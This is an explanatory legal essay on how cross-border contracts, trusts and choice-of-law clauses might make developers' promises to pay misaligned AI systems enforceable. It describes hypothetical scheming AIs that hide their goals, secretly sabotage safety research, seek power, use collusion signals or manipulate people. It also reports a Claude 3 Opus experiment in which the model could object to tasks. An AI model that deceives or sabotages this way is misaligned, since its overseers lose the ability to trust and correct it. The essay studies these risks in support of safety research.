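# Choice of jurisdiction and the public-policy exception in cross-border commitments to AI

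## Why place a promise to an AI outside the developer's home country?

A cross-border commitment to an AI is a promise to spend money or other resources for the benefit of an AI system, with some part of the arrangement outside the developer's home country. Foreign law may govern the contract, a foreign court or arbitrator may hear disputes about it, or a foreign trustee or bank may hold the money. AI safety researchers are interested in such promises because they hope to buy cooperation from AI systems whose goals differ from their developers' goals. No court appears to have ruled on such a promise. Most of the evidence on how well these legal devices work comes from debtors, banks, bondholders and companies under sanctions, who have used them to put assets or obligations beyond a government's reach.

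The home state is the country whose courts and regulators have power over the developer, its managers or its main assets. For a company in California, that means the United States, including California's own courts and laws. The sheltering jurisdiction is the foreign country the parties choose to govern, hold or enforce the promise. Courts in most countries will often apply foreign law and give effect to foreign decisions, but they can refuse when the result would offend the basic principles of their own legal order. Lawyers call this power the public-policy exception, or *ordre public*, and a home state that disliked payments to AIs could invoke it.

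### What the money would buy

A misaligned AI pursues goals that its developers did not intend. Researchers call it a schemer if it also hides this and behaves well for strategic reasons. In June 2025, Julian Stastny, Olli Järviniemi and Buck Shlegeris made a detailed case for paying such systems in Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers*. They focus on an AI that has at most about a 1% chance of winning significant control of the future but can still do damage, for instance by secretly sabotaging safety research. Such an AI should expect a more capable model to replace it soon, and that successor may well not share its goals. A modest but reliable payment might therefore be its best option.

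In return for the promise, the AI would show how it is misaligned, report security holes it knows about, reveal the signals its copies use to collude, or simply stop sabotaging the work. The evidence of misalignment may be worth more than the AI's labour. If a model that everyone trusted admitted to looking for ways to seize power, its developer would have strong reason not to deploy a more dangerous successor.

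Some people think humans should make no such bargains. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, argues this on the grounds that an AI probably would not value promise-keeping for its own sake. But its target is a much larger bargain, in which humans let a young AI grow into a superintelligence that later gives them a share of the universe. The objection is strongest when the AI is due to deliver its side in the future, as in that bargain, and weakest when the AI provides evidence, such as a report of a security hole that humans can check the same day.

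It is also unclear whether money is the right thing to offer. According to Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood and Kyle Fish of the AI company Anthropic let one of Anthropic's models, Claude 3 Opus, object to tasks it did not want to do, and offered up to $4,000 for causes of its choice. The model accepted more than 75% of the time when they offered a deal, and they donated $4,000. But the money changed its behaviour no more than an offer to pass its objection to Fish, who leads Anthropic's work on model welfare.

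### Why an AI would doubt the promise

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein model the relation between humans and advanced AIs as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Each gets 3,000 points if neither attacks and 1,000 if both do. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Both would prefer peace to war, but neither can believe the other's promise of peace, so both attack.

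Among humans, contract law solves many smaller problems of this kind, because a court will make the promisor pay. AIs have no such recourse, because they are the property of the companies that make them and cannot own anything or sue. Some American states have also passed laws that deny them legal personhood. Salib and Goldstein call today's contracts between humans and AIs "unenforceable at best". They propose that legislators give AIs the right to make contracts, hold property and sue for wrongs, but they accept that lawmakers can later abandon these rights, and that no court could enforce a treaty between humans and AIs not to destroy each other. The law can support only ordinary bargains, such as computing power in exchange for a cure for a disease.

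An AI that put the chance of payment at one in four, and valued money in proportion to the amount, would treat a promise of $10 million as worth $2.5 million. The developer could offer more to make up the difference, but Stastny and colleagues point out that an implausibly high offer is harder to believe. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* proposes small payments instead. If a misaligned AI dislikes risk enough, around ten cents a day might secure its cooperation, and a developer can build a long record of paying sums that small. If that is right, foreign law would have little to protect, because the case for going abroad depends on large payments that fall due late.

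### Two ways around the missing legal person

The proposal from Redwood Research is a foundation, and it would work roughly as follows.

1. Founders set up a foundation whose trustees have the duty to represent the interests of misaligned AIs, without breaking the law or endangering humanity.
2. The developer agrees terms with a particular AI and donates money to the foundation, earmarked for that AI.
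3. The developer trains the AI on documents about the deal, so that copies of it at work elsewhere know the terms.
4. As the humans verify the AI's cooperation, the trustees release money for purposes that the AI chooses and that do no harm. Most of it would probably stay in escrow, that is, with a holder who may release it only on agreed conditions, until the world is stable enough for people to look back and judge what the AI did.

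The AI then has to trust the trustees more than the developer. Stastny and colleagues expect that it will be hard to bind trustees to such an unusual duty, so they also want trustees who care about the mission. In a footnote, they add that the United States may not be the ideal jurisdiction for the foundation and that there should be some legal recourse if the board betrays the AI. Their concern there is disloyal trustees. A country whose courts supervise trustees closely may not have courts that would resist a hostile American government, so a founder may have to choose between close supervision and resistance to that pressure.

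Cleo Nardo's *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* (2025), which grew out of a discussion with the law professor Gabriel Weil, relies on individual people instead of the foundation. The developer signs a separate contract with each of several human proxies. Each proxy agrees to recommend publicly that AIs work for the developer, and the developer agrees to pay the proxy if checks show that the AI complied and would spend the money acceptably. This exchange meets the common-law requirement that both sides take on obligations. The AI is not a party to the contract. Each proxy makes the AI a separate promise, which is not legally binding, to follow its instructions in spending the payment or any money a court awards if the developer fails to pay.

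Under this arrangement, courts only have to enforce a human being's contract, which they already do. The AI has to trust only that the courts will enforce it and that the proxy will keep a personal promise. Nardo suggests that AIs would name the people they trust and would want some of them to live in Australia, Britain, China, the European Union and other places, since most of the obvious candidates are American.

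Spreading the proxies across countries gives only partial protection. If one government seizes what its own residents hold, the proxies elsewhere keep theirs. But all of them are waiting for money from the same developer, so a ban on payment in the developer's home state would affect every contract at once. A proxy might also be tempted to keep the money, which led one commenter to suggest placing it with an escrow agent from the start. Another commenter, a lawyer who practises in Britain and the EU, asked under *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* what would stop a developer from bankrupting a proxy or settling quietly, and listed forum shopping, the search for the most convenient court, among the scheme's weak points. Nardo has moved away from legal mechanisms and now thinks most of the credibility will come from particular people's habit of keeping promises.

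### Expropriation and unwilling governments

Even if the developer pays into an account opened for the AI and hands over the passwords, the AI has reason to wonder how long it will keep any money it does not spend at once. Human owners are partly protected because other people object when a government takes property, but an AI could count on much less of this protection. Many people would not think it had interests worth defending. They would also have no need to fear for their own savings, since the line between humans and AIs is an obvious place for a government to stop. And because trade between humans and AIs hardly exists yet, few would see a loss in ending it. This worry is greatest for long-term assets such as company shares or a trust fund, because an AI that still has no legal standing in ten years may be unable to use them. Early payment avoids part of the problem.

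Governments may object well before any payment is made. Stephen Fowler, commenting on Nardo's post on the forum LessWrong, wrote that he suspected, but could not prove, that the whole approach "would be totally unpalatable to any major government". His reasons were that prominent researchers would come to feel bound to a non-human entity, and that a clever system could use those obligations to manipulate people. An AI company also has no mandate to bargain on behalf of its country, and a government that took the risk from AI seriously could well regard private talks with a system known to be misaligned as a threat to national security. One answer is that the government should do the bargaining itself, which would be a fine solution where it is willing.

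A commenter under *Making deals with early schemers* compared the offer to negotiating with terrorists. The reply was that refusing ransom works because it discourages kidnappers from making threats, whereas here the AI is already misaligned and humans are better off if it comes forward. That seems right, but it may not persuade a legislature. The most valuable thing an AI can offer is alarming evidence about itself. Once it has handed that over, the public has a new reason to be frightened and the developer already has what it bargained for. Hostility is therefore most likely to arise between the AI's performance and its payment, so a foreign arrangement would have to cover that period.

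### One promise and four separate questions

For example, a developer in California might promise US$10 million for the benefit of one of its AIs, under a contract governed by English law that sends disputes to arbitration in London. The developer would owe the money to the trustee of a purpose trust in the Cayman Islands, which serves a stated purpose and has no beneficiary able to sue. The trust would bank in Singapore. The AI's weights, the numerical values from training that define the model, would stay in the United States with the computers that run it.

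People who say that such a deal is "offshore" tend to run together four questions, which have different answers here.

| Question | Answer in the example |
|---|---|
| Which law governs the promise? | English law |
| Who decides a dispute? | Arbitrators in London |
| Who will enforce the decision? | Courts where the developer has assets, chiefly American ones |
| Who physically controls the money and the AI? | The developer has the money until it pays; the trustee and its Singapore bank have it afterwards. The developer has the AI throughout |

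A choice-of-law clause, the contract term that selects English law, determines how the arbitrators will interpret the promise. A forum-selection clause would have named a country's courts in place of the arbitrators. Neither clause moves any money. If the developer refuses to pay, the trustee may win in London and still need an American court to seize an American bank balance. But if the $10 million is already in Singapore, the trustee may be able to spend it for years without going to court.

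The AI itself stays in the home country even when the promise is placed abroad. A trust can continue to serve its purpose after the developer deletes the model, but its value to the AI depends on what the AI wanted. A payment in computing time for the AI's own use, for example, would be worthless without its weights.

### How hostile is the home state?

A home state may be more or less hostile to a promise made to an AI, and an arrangement that survives milder measures may fail under stronger ones. Under non-recognition, the state's courts refuse to enforce the promise. A California judge would reject the trustee's claim, but the developer could still pay, and the trustee could still pursue any assets the developer has in other countries. Courts can refuse enforcement under the public-policy exception, without new legislation.

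Under prohibition, the home state forbids payment, usually by a statute or a regulator's order. A developer that sends the $10 million after that breaks that state's law, even if it still owes the debt under English law. Money that left the country before the ban is safer, as long as the home state does no more than forbid payment.

The home state can compel people to undo the promise. It might order the developer's directors to bring the money back from Singapore, or to use any powers they kept over the trust to dismiss the trustee, and fine or jail them if they refuse. Because such an order is directed at people, the money's location matters less than who can still recall it.

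### Willing and unwilling developers

How much foreign law helps depends on whether the developer still wants to pay. A willing developer doesn't need help against non-recognition, because it can pay anyway, as Greenblatt and Fish did with no court to enforce the promise. Choosing English law does almost nothing to help it against prohibition, because its staff and offices are in the United States and will bear the penalties. The choice helps only if the money has already been transferred, or if somebody outside the home state's power can pay instead. Compulsion is worse still, because the directors may have to do everything in their power to empty the trust even if they want to preserve it.

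If the developer wants to escape its promise, the trustee needs a tribunal that will hear the claim and assets against which to enforce the decision. English law and London arbitration can help a good deal here, provided the developer has property outside its home state. A hostile government also gives such a developer a respectable excuse, because it can say that it would pay if the law allowed. A foreign tribunal that disregarded the home state's ban would remove that excuse. If the home state is friendly, its own courts will enforce the contract and the foreign clauses add little.

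A developer that doesn't want to keep its promise may also prefer a foreign forum. It could choose a place where lawsuits are slow and expensive, or a trustee who depends on the developer for business. An AI therefore could not treat a foreign forum or trustee in its contract as proof of good faith.

The same company may be both kinds of developer at different times. If most of the money is held in escrow until people can judge the AI's conduct in retrospect, the managers who made the promise may have left or sold the company by then. Their successors could avoid paying even without a hostile government. Payment depends on whether the AI cooperated, and Stastny and colleagues would make the foundation responsible for ensuring that the AI's weights and the records of its important conversations are kept for that later judgment. In the example, these are all on the developer's computers in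 the United States, where the developer could lose them or a court could order their destruction.

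## Will a home court respect a contract's choice of foreign law or a foreign court?

Courts in nearly every country let the parties to a commercial contract choose the law that governs it. Symeonides's *Party Autonomy Then and Now* (2025) cites a 2015 survey of lawyers from 161 countries in which only eleven countries did not allow this, and three of those have since changed their laws. Choosing a court is also widely accepted. But all these systems make exceptions, which matter most when a state objects to the promise itself.

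### What each clause does by itself

A choice-of-law clause leaves open where the parties may sue. If the California developer's contract chose English law and had no forum or arbitration clause, either side could sue in California. The judge would first use California's rules to decide whether to apply English law and, if so, would have to learn what that law is, usually from expert witnesses.

Coyle and Richardson explain in *Enforcing Inbound Forum Selection Clauses in State Court* that a forum-selection clause can redirect a lawsuit from one court to another and can also give the chosen court personal jurisdiction, meaning power over a particular party. With a clause naming the High Court in London, the trustee could sue a California company there even if the company did no business in England. Only an exclusive clause obliges the parties to stay out of other courts.

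If a contract names a court but no governing law, the chosen court uses its own rules to decide which law applies. English courts once generally assumed that parties who chose to have their disputes heard in England also wanted English law. They now follow the Rome I Regulation, a 2008 European Union law that Britain kept after Brexit. Under the regulation, an exclusive choice of court is only one sign that the parties also chose that country's law.

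For a promise that the home state dislikes, the choice of forum matters more. London arbitrators would start from the parties' choice of English law and have no reason to apply an American test to it, as an American court would. The dispute could still reach an American court if the developer sued at home to have the promise declared void, or if the trustee went after American assets. A government could also sue, since it never signed the contract. In *EEOC v. Waffle House* (2002), the US Supreme Court held that a worker's agreement to arbitrate did not stop a federal agency from suing the employer on the worker's behalf.

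### When an American court sends a dispute abroad

Many American courts used to ignore forum clauses, reasoning that private parties could not "oust" a court of its jurisdiction. The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *The Bremen v. Zapata Off-Shore Co.* (1972) ended this practice in federal shipping cases, and other courts followed. Zapata, a Houston company, had hired a German firm, Unterweser, to tow a drilling rig from Louisiana to Italy under a contract that sent disputes to court in London. A storm damaged the rig in the Gulf of Mexico, and Zapata sued in Tampa for $3.5 million. It had reason to avoid London, where the court would probably have upheld contract terms that freed Unterweser from liability. American courts refused to enforce such terms for towage in American waters.

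The Supreme Court held that the London clause should control unless Zapata could show fraud or overreaching, or that enforcement would be "unreasonable and unjust". Inconvenience would count only if a trial in London would in practice deprive Zapata of its day in court. But the Court added that judges should not enforce a clause if doing so would violate a strong public policy, set by statute or case law, of the place where the suit is brought. It also warned that sending "an essentially American controversy" to a remote court that would apply foreign law might violate such a policy.

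That warning matters for the running example because only the Cayman trustee and the Singapore bank make it international. A developer that promised the same money to a foundation in San Francisco, under English law and with disputes resolved in London, would be much more exposed to that risk.

The U.S. Supreme Court later enforced a choice-of-court clause that had not been negotiated, in *Carnival Cruise Lines v. Shute* (1991). A couple from Washington State sued at home after the wife slipped on a deck mat, although their cruise ticket required them to sue in Florida. The Court reversed an appeals court that had refused to enforce the clause, partly because of evidence that the couple were physically and financially unable to litigate in Florida. Human proxies who signed a developer's standard form would therefore find it hard to escape its choice of court by arguing only that they had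 no chance to negotiate it.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Atlantic Marine* decision (2013) made forum-selection clauses even harder to resist in federal court. If the clause is valid, the judge should ordinarily transfer the case to the chosen court. According to Cleary Gottlieb's summary, *Supreme Court Enforces Forum-Selection Clauses* (2013), the judge should refuse only in extraordinary circumstances unrelated to the parties' convenience. A federal judge cannot transfer a case to another country, so if the chosen court is foreign, the judge applies the same standard and dismisses the case.

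*Enforcing Outbound Forum Selection Clauses in State Court* (Coyle and Richardson, 2021) examined nearly 900 state cases in which a contract named a court other than the one where the plaintiff had sued, and counted how often the clause was enforced. John Coyle, a law professor at the University of North Carolina, combined these results with federal data in *The Data on How State and Federal Courts Enforce Forum Selection Clauses* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2023).

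| Courts | Period | Share of disputed clauses enforced |
|---|---|---|
| All state courts | 1972–2019 | 77% |
| All state courts | 2010–2020 | 79% |
| California state courts | 2010–2020 | 78% |
| All federal trial courts | 2014–2020 | 88% |
| Federal trial courts in the Ninth Circuit, which includes California | 2014–2020 | 81% |

Between 2010 and 2020, state courts in Georgia enforced 54% of clauses, while those in Delaware and Florida enforced all of them. When state courts refused to enforce a clause, it was almost always because they found it unreasonable (12% of all cases) or contrary to public policy (8%), according to a summary on the website Conflict of Laws.

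These rates cover only clauses that parties contested in court, mostly in disputes where the state did not object to the underlying contract. The 8% is therefore a poor guide to what would happen after a state banned payments to AIs, because a judge would then have to weigh that specific ban.

### The Lloyd's investors

American courts have come closest to this problem in a group of cases about Lloyd's of London, the insurance market. In the 1970s and 1980s Lloyd's recruited thousands of Americans as "Names", investors who pledged their entire wealth to back insurance policies. Many faced ruinous losses and sued in the United States, alleging that Lloyd's had concealed the risks. They had agreed to English law and to English courts or arbitration. But American securities statutes void any term in which an investor waives the statutes' protection, and the choice-of-law and forum clauses together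 seemed to do that.

In *Roby v. Corporation of Lloyd's* (1993), the federal appeals court in New York still held the investors to their agreements. The court found that English law gave them adequate remedies for fraud and misrepresentation, though less generous ones than American law. It said it would have refused to enforce the clauses if the investors had shown that English remedies were too weak to deter British firms from defrauding Americans.

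The Ninth Circuit, whose decisions bind federal trial courts in California, reached the same result in *Richards v. Lloyd's of London* (1998), after a smaller panel of its judges had sided with the investors. The majority thought the ban on waivers did not by itself settle an international case, so it applied the test from *The Bremen*. Three dissenting judges objected that the statute's wording did not allow this. In all, eight federal appeals courts ruled for Lloyd's.

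These decisions suggest that a foreign arrangement could work, since the courts enforced choices of foreign law and foreign courts against American citizens despite a federal statute. But they depended on English law having a substitute for the American protection. If the home state only regulated promises to AIs, for example by requiring disclosure, English rules might be close enough. But English law has no substitute for a ban on payment, because it would give the trustee the money that the ban withholds, so the reservation in *Roby* would probably apply.

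### Statutes that defeat the clauses

A legislature can also restrict these clauses directly. Section 925 of California's Labor Code bars employers from requiring employees who mainly live and work in California, as a condition of the job, to litigate or arbitrate a California claim elsewhere or to give up the protection of California law. The employee can void such a term and have the case heard in California under California law. The section covers contracts made or changed since the start of 2017, except where the employee's own lawyer negotiated the clause.

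Some federal courts disregard state statutes of this kind. Coyle gives this as one of the two main reasons federal courts enforce more clauses. The Ninth Circuit, however, gave effect to section 925 in *DePuy Synthes Sales v. Howmedica Osteonics* (2022). A salesman had used it to void a clause that required him to litigate in New Jersey, and the court held that the *Atlantic Marine* rule did not apply because no valid clause remained.

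If California's legislature were hostile to promises made to AIs, it could pass a similar law for them. That law might defeat a clause choosing the High Court in London, but it would be less likely to defeat a clause choosing London arbitration, because the Federal Arbitration Act overrides state laws that single out arbitration agreements for worse treatment. Congress could make an exception to its own Act, so the example's arbitration clause is more at risk from Congress than from California's legislature.

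Where no statute restricts them, California courts are fairly willing to enforce forum clauses. California does not let people sign away a jury trial in its own courts before a dispute arises. Even so, in *EpicentRx v. Superior Court* (2025), the state's Supreme Court held that a forum clause was not unenforceable merely because it sent the case to a Delaware court that sits without juries.

### Section 187, limb by limb

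If an American court does hear the dispute, it must decide whether to apply English law. The most influential test is section 187 of the *Restatement (Second) of Conflict of Laws* (1971). The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors, wrote the Restatement as a summary of American case law, and it has no force until courts adopt it. California's Supreme Court adopted section 187 in *Nedlloyd Lines v. Superior Court* (1992), and a federal court in California must use the same test for claims under state law.

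The court applies the chosen law to any question that the parties could have settled with an explicit term in the contract. *The Current Status of the Contractual Choice of Law Clause Provisions* (Little, 2025) gives the example of a trust whose trustee is to receive the highest commission that another state allows. If the home state caps commissions at 5% and the other state at 4%, the parties could have written 4% into the contract, so the court follows their choice. If the home cap is 4% and the other state's is 5%, they could not have agreed on 5% at home, so the choice has to pass the rest of the test.

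In the example, English law would settle when payment is due, how to read an unclear definition of "cooperation", and perhaps what happens if the developer retires the model early. But the parties cannot decide by agreement whether the promise is legal.

**A connection or a good reason.** For questions beyond the parties' control, the chosen state needs a substantial relationship to the parties or the transaction, or there must be another reasonable basis for the choice. The parties, the bank and the AI are all based outside England. But Little, one of the drafters of the next restatement, notes that courts accept a choice of well-developed law that the parties know, even without a connection to the place. English law would probably qualify because it is neutral between a Californian company and a Cayman trustee, and Cayman law derives largely from it.

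Little adds that courts may properly ask whether the main motive was to avoid the law of a state with a strong claim to govern. That motive would be easy to find here. A developer that announced it had chosen English law to escape American hostility would give its opponents their best evidence of it, although the same announcement might make the promise more credible to an AI.

**The fundamental policy of a more interested state.** Even a reasonable choice fails if all three of the following are true:

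1. Another state's law would have governed the contract if the parties had made no choice.
2. That state has a materially greater interest in the issue than the chosen state.
3. Applying the chosen law would be contrary to a fundamental policy of that state.

Without the clause, a court would look at where the parties are based, where they negotiated and performed the contract, and where its subject matter is. Most of these factors point to California. The developer is based there and would presumably negotiate there, and the AI does its work in the United States, although the payment goes to Singapore.

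A court can uphold a choice-of-law clause after comparing the interests of the places involved. *Substance-Targeted Choice-of-Law Clauses* discusses *Stone Surgical v. Stryker* (2017), in which a salesman in Louisiana had agreed with a Michigan company that Michigan law would govern his contract. Michigan favours agreements not to compete, while Louisiana severely restricts them. The federal appeals court applied Michigan law because Michigan had an interest in protecting its own company, so Louisiana's interest was not materially greater. England has no comparable interest in the example, because no English person or business gains or loses from the result. It would have a stronger claim if the trustee were a London charity and the money were in a London bank.

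The example therefore depends on whether California has a fundamental policy against the promise. A difference between the two laws is not enough, but the policy need not be a grand moral principle. Hinshaw & Culbertson's *Insurance Policy Choice of Law Provision Again Faces Public Policy Challenge* reports that in *Pitzer College v. Indian Harbor Insurance* (2019), California's Supreme Court treated as fundamental policy the rule that an insurer cannot reject a claim for lateness unless the delay harmed it. A statute that makes a type of contract illegal is a standard example of fundamental policy, so a ban on promises to AIs would almost certainly count. It is harder to say whether existing AI laws already express such a policy.

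English law offers one advantage under this test. English courts will enforce a promise made in a deed, a document signed with certain formalities, even if the person who makes it gets nothing in return. American courts generally require an exchange, but according to the official commentary to section 187, that requirement rarely reflects fundamental policy. A California court could therefore enforce a deed in favour of an AI's trustee even if California contract law would treat it as an unenforceable promise of a gift, provided the state had no policy against paying AIs as such.

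The ban might also come years after the contract. *Choice of Law and Time, Part II* proposes that when mandatory rules change, courts should generally apply whichever version upholds the contract, but accepts that a current policy may sometimes be important enough to override what the parties expected. Youseph Farah, a scholar of dispute resolution, argues that public policy should defeat a forum clause only if the parties could reasonably have foreseen the obstacle. That limit would not help much here, since people who place a promise abroad because they expect hostility at home can hardly say the ban was unforeseeable. If the new statute expressly covered existing contracts, a court would also have little choice but to apply it.

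### American rules beyond section 187

The institute is now rewriting the test. Its draft section 8.02, as Little describes it, no longer requires the objecting state to have a materially greater interest. It is enough that the chosen law is contrary to a fundamental policy of the state whose law would otherwise govern. The draft also expressly requires a court to follow a local statute that directs it to apply local law. In the example, removing the comparison of interests would do the trustee little harm, because England's interest is so weak. It would do more harm if the contract had real English connections.

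The American Law Institute's governing council has approved section 8.02. The institute's members approved a draft containing contract rules on 18 May 2026, according to its *Annual Meeting Daily Update* (2026). The announcement lists the draft's chapters but not its sections, so it is unclear whether the members approved section 8.02. The institute scheduled a further meeting of the project's advisers for November 2026. The old section 187 remains the test that California courts have adopted.

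Transnational Litigation Blog's *Idiosyncratic Approaches to Enforcing Choice-of-Law Clauses* counts about twenty states that have never adopted section 187. Courts in ten of them ask only whether the clause offends public policy. Kentucky's courts ignore choice-of-law clauses. Minnesota enforces a choice made in good faith "and without an intent to evade the law", a standard that a contract designed to survive a hostile home government could have trouble meeting.

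New York gives the strongest protection to the choice of its own law. Under its General Obligations Law, parties to a contract worth at least $250,000 can choose New York law even if the deal has no connection with the state. If the contract is worth at least $1 million, chooses New York law and submits to New York's courts, those courts must also hear the case. The rule on choice of law excludes contracts for personal services and household purposes. A $10 million promise to an AI's trustee could be large enough to qualify, and choosing New York might then help if California law were hostile to the promise. But the statutes do not bind California judges, and choosing New York would not avoid a federal ban. If a contract chooses English law, New York's courts apply their ordinary test, under which the contract must have a reasonable relation to England and the chosen law must not conflict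 with public policy.

Federal maritime law gives stronger protection to a contract's choice of law. In *Great Lakes Insurance v. Raiders Retreat Realty* (2024), a Pennsylvania company's yacht had run aground and its insurer refused to pay. The policy specified New York law, but the owner wanted to rely on Pennsylvania's rules against bad-faith insurers. The Supreme Court unanimously held that a single state's public policy could not defeat the clause. It left exceptions for choices that conflict with a federal statute or an established federal maritime policy, or that have no reasonable basis. A promise to an AI is not a maritime contract, so a trustee could cite the case only by analogy. Even under this rule, an act of Congress against such payments would override the contract's choice of law.

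### The Hague Convention and the Rome I Regulation

Many countries outside the United States have turned respect for exclusive forum clauses into a treaty duty. Under the Hague Convention on Choice of Court Agreements (2005), the chosen court must hear the case, and courts in other member countries must suspend or dismiss any rival suit. They may keep the case only if one of these exceptions applies:

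- The agreement is void under the law of the chosen court's country.
- A party lacked the legal capacity to make it.
- Giving effect to it would cause manifest injustice or be manifestly contrary to the public policy of the court asked to step aside.
- Exceptional circumstances beyond the parties' control prevent them from carrying it out.
- The chosen court has decided not to hear the case.

The European Union, Britain and Singapore are all bound by the convention. The United States signed it in 2009 but has not ratified it, so a California court is not bound by it. The convention also excludes arbitration, which a separate treaty covers. If a German developer's contract named the High Court in London and the developer sued in Germany to escape its promise, the German court would have to refuse to hear the case unless enforcing the clause was manifestly contrary to German public policy.

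Article 3 of the Rome I Regulation gives the parties more freedom to choose the governing law than section 187 does. They need neither a connection with the chosen country nor a good reason for choosing it. But if everything else about the contract is in one country, the rules that country does not let people contract out of still apply. A German developer promising money to a German foundation for an AI in Germany would still be bound by all such German rules, even if the contract chose foreign law.

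When a contract is truly international, only a smaller group of local rules, called overriding mandatory provisions, can displace the chosen law. Article 9(1) defines them as rules that a country regards as crucial for protecting public interests such as its political, social or economic organisation. Under Article 9(2), a court may always apply its own country's overriding mandatory provisions.

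The EU's Court of Justice has told national judges to use the label sparingly. In *Unamar* (2013), decided under the treaty that preceded Rome I, a Belgian shipping agent had a contract under Bulgarian law but wanted the stronger protection that Belgian law gives agents. Bulgarian law already met the EU's minimum standard, and the Court held that the Belgian judge could set it aside only after a detailed finding that Belgium's legislature considered the extra protection crucial. A European ban on paying AIs, framed as a safety measure, could pass that test far more easily than a rule protecting one party to a commercial deal.

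Article 9(2) protects only the rules of the country where the court sits. An English judge hearing the trustee's claim against the California developer could use it to apply a British ban, but not an American one. An American ban would need another legal basis, such as the rules on payments that are illegal where they are due, though in the example the money is due in Singapore.

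## When may a court refuse foreign law, judgments or awards on public-policy grounds?

Courts use the public-policy exception sparingly, because a court that refused foreign law whenever it differed from its own would in practice apply only local law.

### A narrow test

The best-known American statement of the exception comes from a lawsuit over a road accident. Standard Oil employees ran down and killed Everett Loucks, a New Yorker, on a Massachusetts highway. Massachusetts law entitled his family to between $500 and $10,000, depending on how much the company or its employees were at fault. New York measured such damages differently, so its courts had to decide whether that difference justified refusing the family's claim.

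Writing for New York's highest court, Benjamin Cardozo held in *Loucks v. Standard Oil* (1918) that a court should refuse to apply foreign law only if helping the claimant would violate a "fundamental principle of justice", a "prevalent conception of good morals" or a "deep-rooted tradition of the common weal". A lack of New York legislation on the subject would not be enough. This helps the trustee in the running example, because American law could give AIs no right to payment without having a policy against such payments.

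New York's courts still use Cardozo's test. In *Welsbach Electric v. MasTec* (2006), the state's highest court enforced a subcontract's choice of Florida law, although New York law would have voided the disputed payment term.

The European rule is similarly strict. Under Article 21 of the Rome I Regulation (European Parliament and Council, *Regulation (EC) No 593/2008*, 2008), a court may refuse to apply a rule of foreign law only if the result is "manifestly incompatible" with its own public policy. The word "manifestly" limits the exception to clear conflicts. Martiny (2012), in *Public Policy*, an entry in a Max Planck encyclopedia of European private law, notes that the Hague conventions use the same standard. He adds that lawyers agree the exception is for rare cases but often disagree about which cases qualify.

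One of the rare successes arose from Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990. Iraqi forces seized ten aircraft belonging to Kuwait Airways, and Iraq's government then issued Resolution 369, which dissolved the airline and gave its property to Iraqi Airways. When Kuwait Airways sued in London, Iraqi Airways relied on the resolution to show that it owned the planes. In *Kuwait Airways v. Iraqi Airways* (2002), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, refused to recognise the resolution, with one judge dissenting. *Public policy und die Wirkungen des Völkerrechts im englischen internationalen Privatrecht* reprints part of the official summary, which states that English judges may consider international law when deciding whether to recognise a foreign law, provided the standard it sets is clear and manageable. That condition was easy to meet here because the UN Security Council had condemned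 the invasion and told governments not to recognise the annexation.

### The result in the case and its link to the court

A judge applying the public-policy exception looks at the foreign rule's effect in the particular case. As Martiny explains, a foreign law can be offensive in the abstract without producing an intolerable result. For example, a foreign law might give a daughter half as much of an inheritance as her brother, but if a man leaves only two daughters, they share equally and neither loses anything to a brother.

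How the trustee would spend the $10 million may therefore matter. Even a judge who believed that an AI should never own anything might find little wrong with the payment if the AI had asked for the money to go to malaria prevention. The same rule of English law would have a more troubling result if the trustee would use the money to rent computers on which the AI could pursue its own projects. The developer could reduce the legal risk by limiting what the trustee may buy, but this might make the promise less valuable to the AI.

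Many legal systems also require a real connection between the case and the court's country, usually through a party's nationality or residence. French decisions on polygamy are an example. In *Chemouni* (1958), France's highest civil court accepted that a second wife could claim maintenance from a husband who had married her in Tunisia, where the marriage was lawful. In *Baaziz* (1988), the same court refused to let a man's second marriage, in Algeria, have effects against his first wife, who was French.

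In the running example, the dispute is most closely connected with the United States, where the developer and the AI are. If the trustee asked a German court to seize money the developer kept in a German bank, Germany would have much less to do with the dispute. A German judge might enforce the promise even if German public policy would forbid a similar promise between a German company and a German foundation. This gives the trustee a reason to look for assets in countries that have no other connection with the deal.

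### What replaces the rejected foreign law

After rejecting a foreign rule, the court still has to decide the case. In *Kuwait Airways*, the judges disregarded Resolution 369 and applied the ordinary Iraqi rules on wrongful taking of property, which supported the claim. Italy's statute requires judges to look first for another country's law that has a connection with the case, and to use Italian law only if they find none. Courts elsewhere often apply their own law without this search.

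The trustee would prefer a court to remove as little as possible. If the contract promised $8 million for charity and $2 million for the AI's computing, a judge who objected only to the computing could still enforce the rest. But if the judge objected to any promise made for an AI's benefit, no English law would remain to support the claim. An American judge would then probably apply California law.

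Martiny observes that European courts now avoid the public-policy exception where they can and apply overriding mandatory rules instead, so they need not find the foreign law offensive. The exception's narrowness therefore helps the trustee most where the legislature has not acted.

### Foreign judgments

Suppose the contract had named the High Court in London instead of arbitrators, and the trustee won there and brought the judgment to California. Pittman (1989), in *The Public Policy Exception to the Recognition of Foreign Judgments*, distinguishes recognition, in which the American court accepts the matter as settled, from enforcement, in which it also grants the relief the foreign court ordered, for instance by letting the trustee seize a bank account. If the developer had won in London instead, it might need only recognition, to stop the trustee from suing again in California.

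Courts generally tolerate more in a foreign judgment than in a foreign law they are asked to apply themselves. French lawyers call this the attenuated effect of public policy. For example, the US Constitution guarantees a jury in federal civil cases, and state constitutions contain similar guarantees, but American courts still enforce foreign money judgments reached without a jury (The Volokh Conspiracy, *But What If Foreign Law Is Very Bad?*, 2012). Nearly every other country decides most civil cases without a jury, so refusing these judgments would burden trade too much.

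The leading American precedent is *Hilton v. Guyot* (1895), in which the US Supreme Court held that American courts should recognise fair foreign judgments out of comity, or respect for other legal systems, unless they violate American public policy. Recognition is now mostly a matter of state law. According to Pittman, American courts rarely refuse a foreign judgment on public-policy grounds, although the losing party can raise the objection in almost any case.

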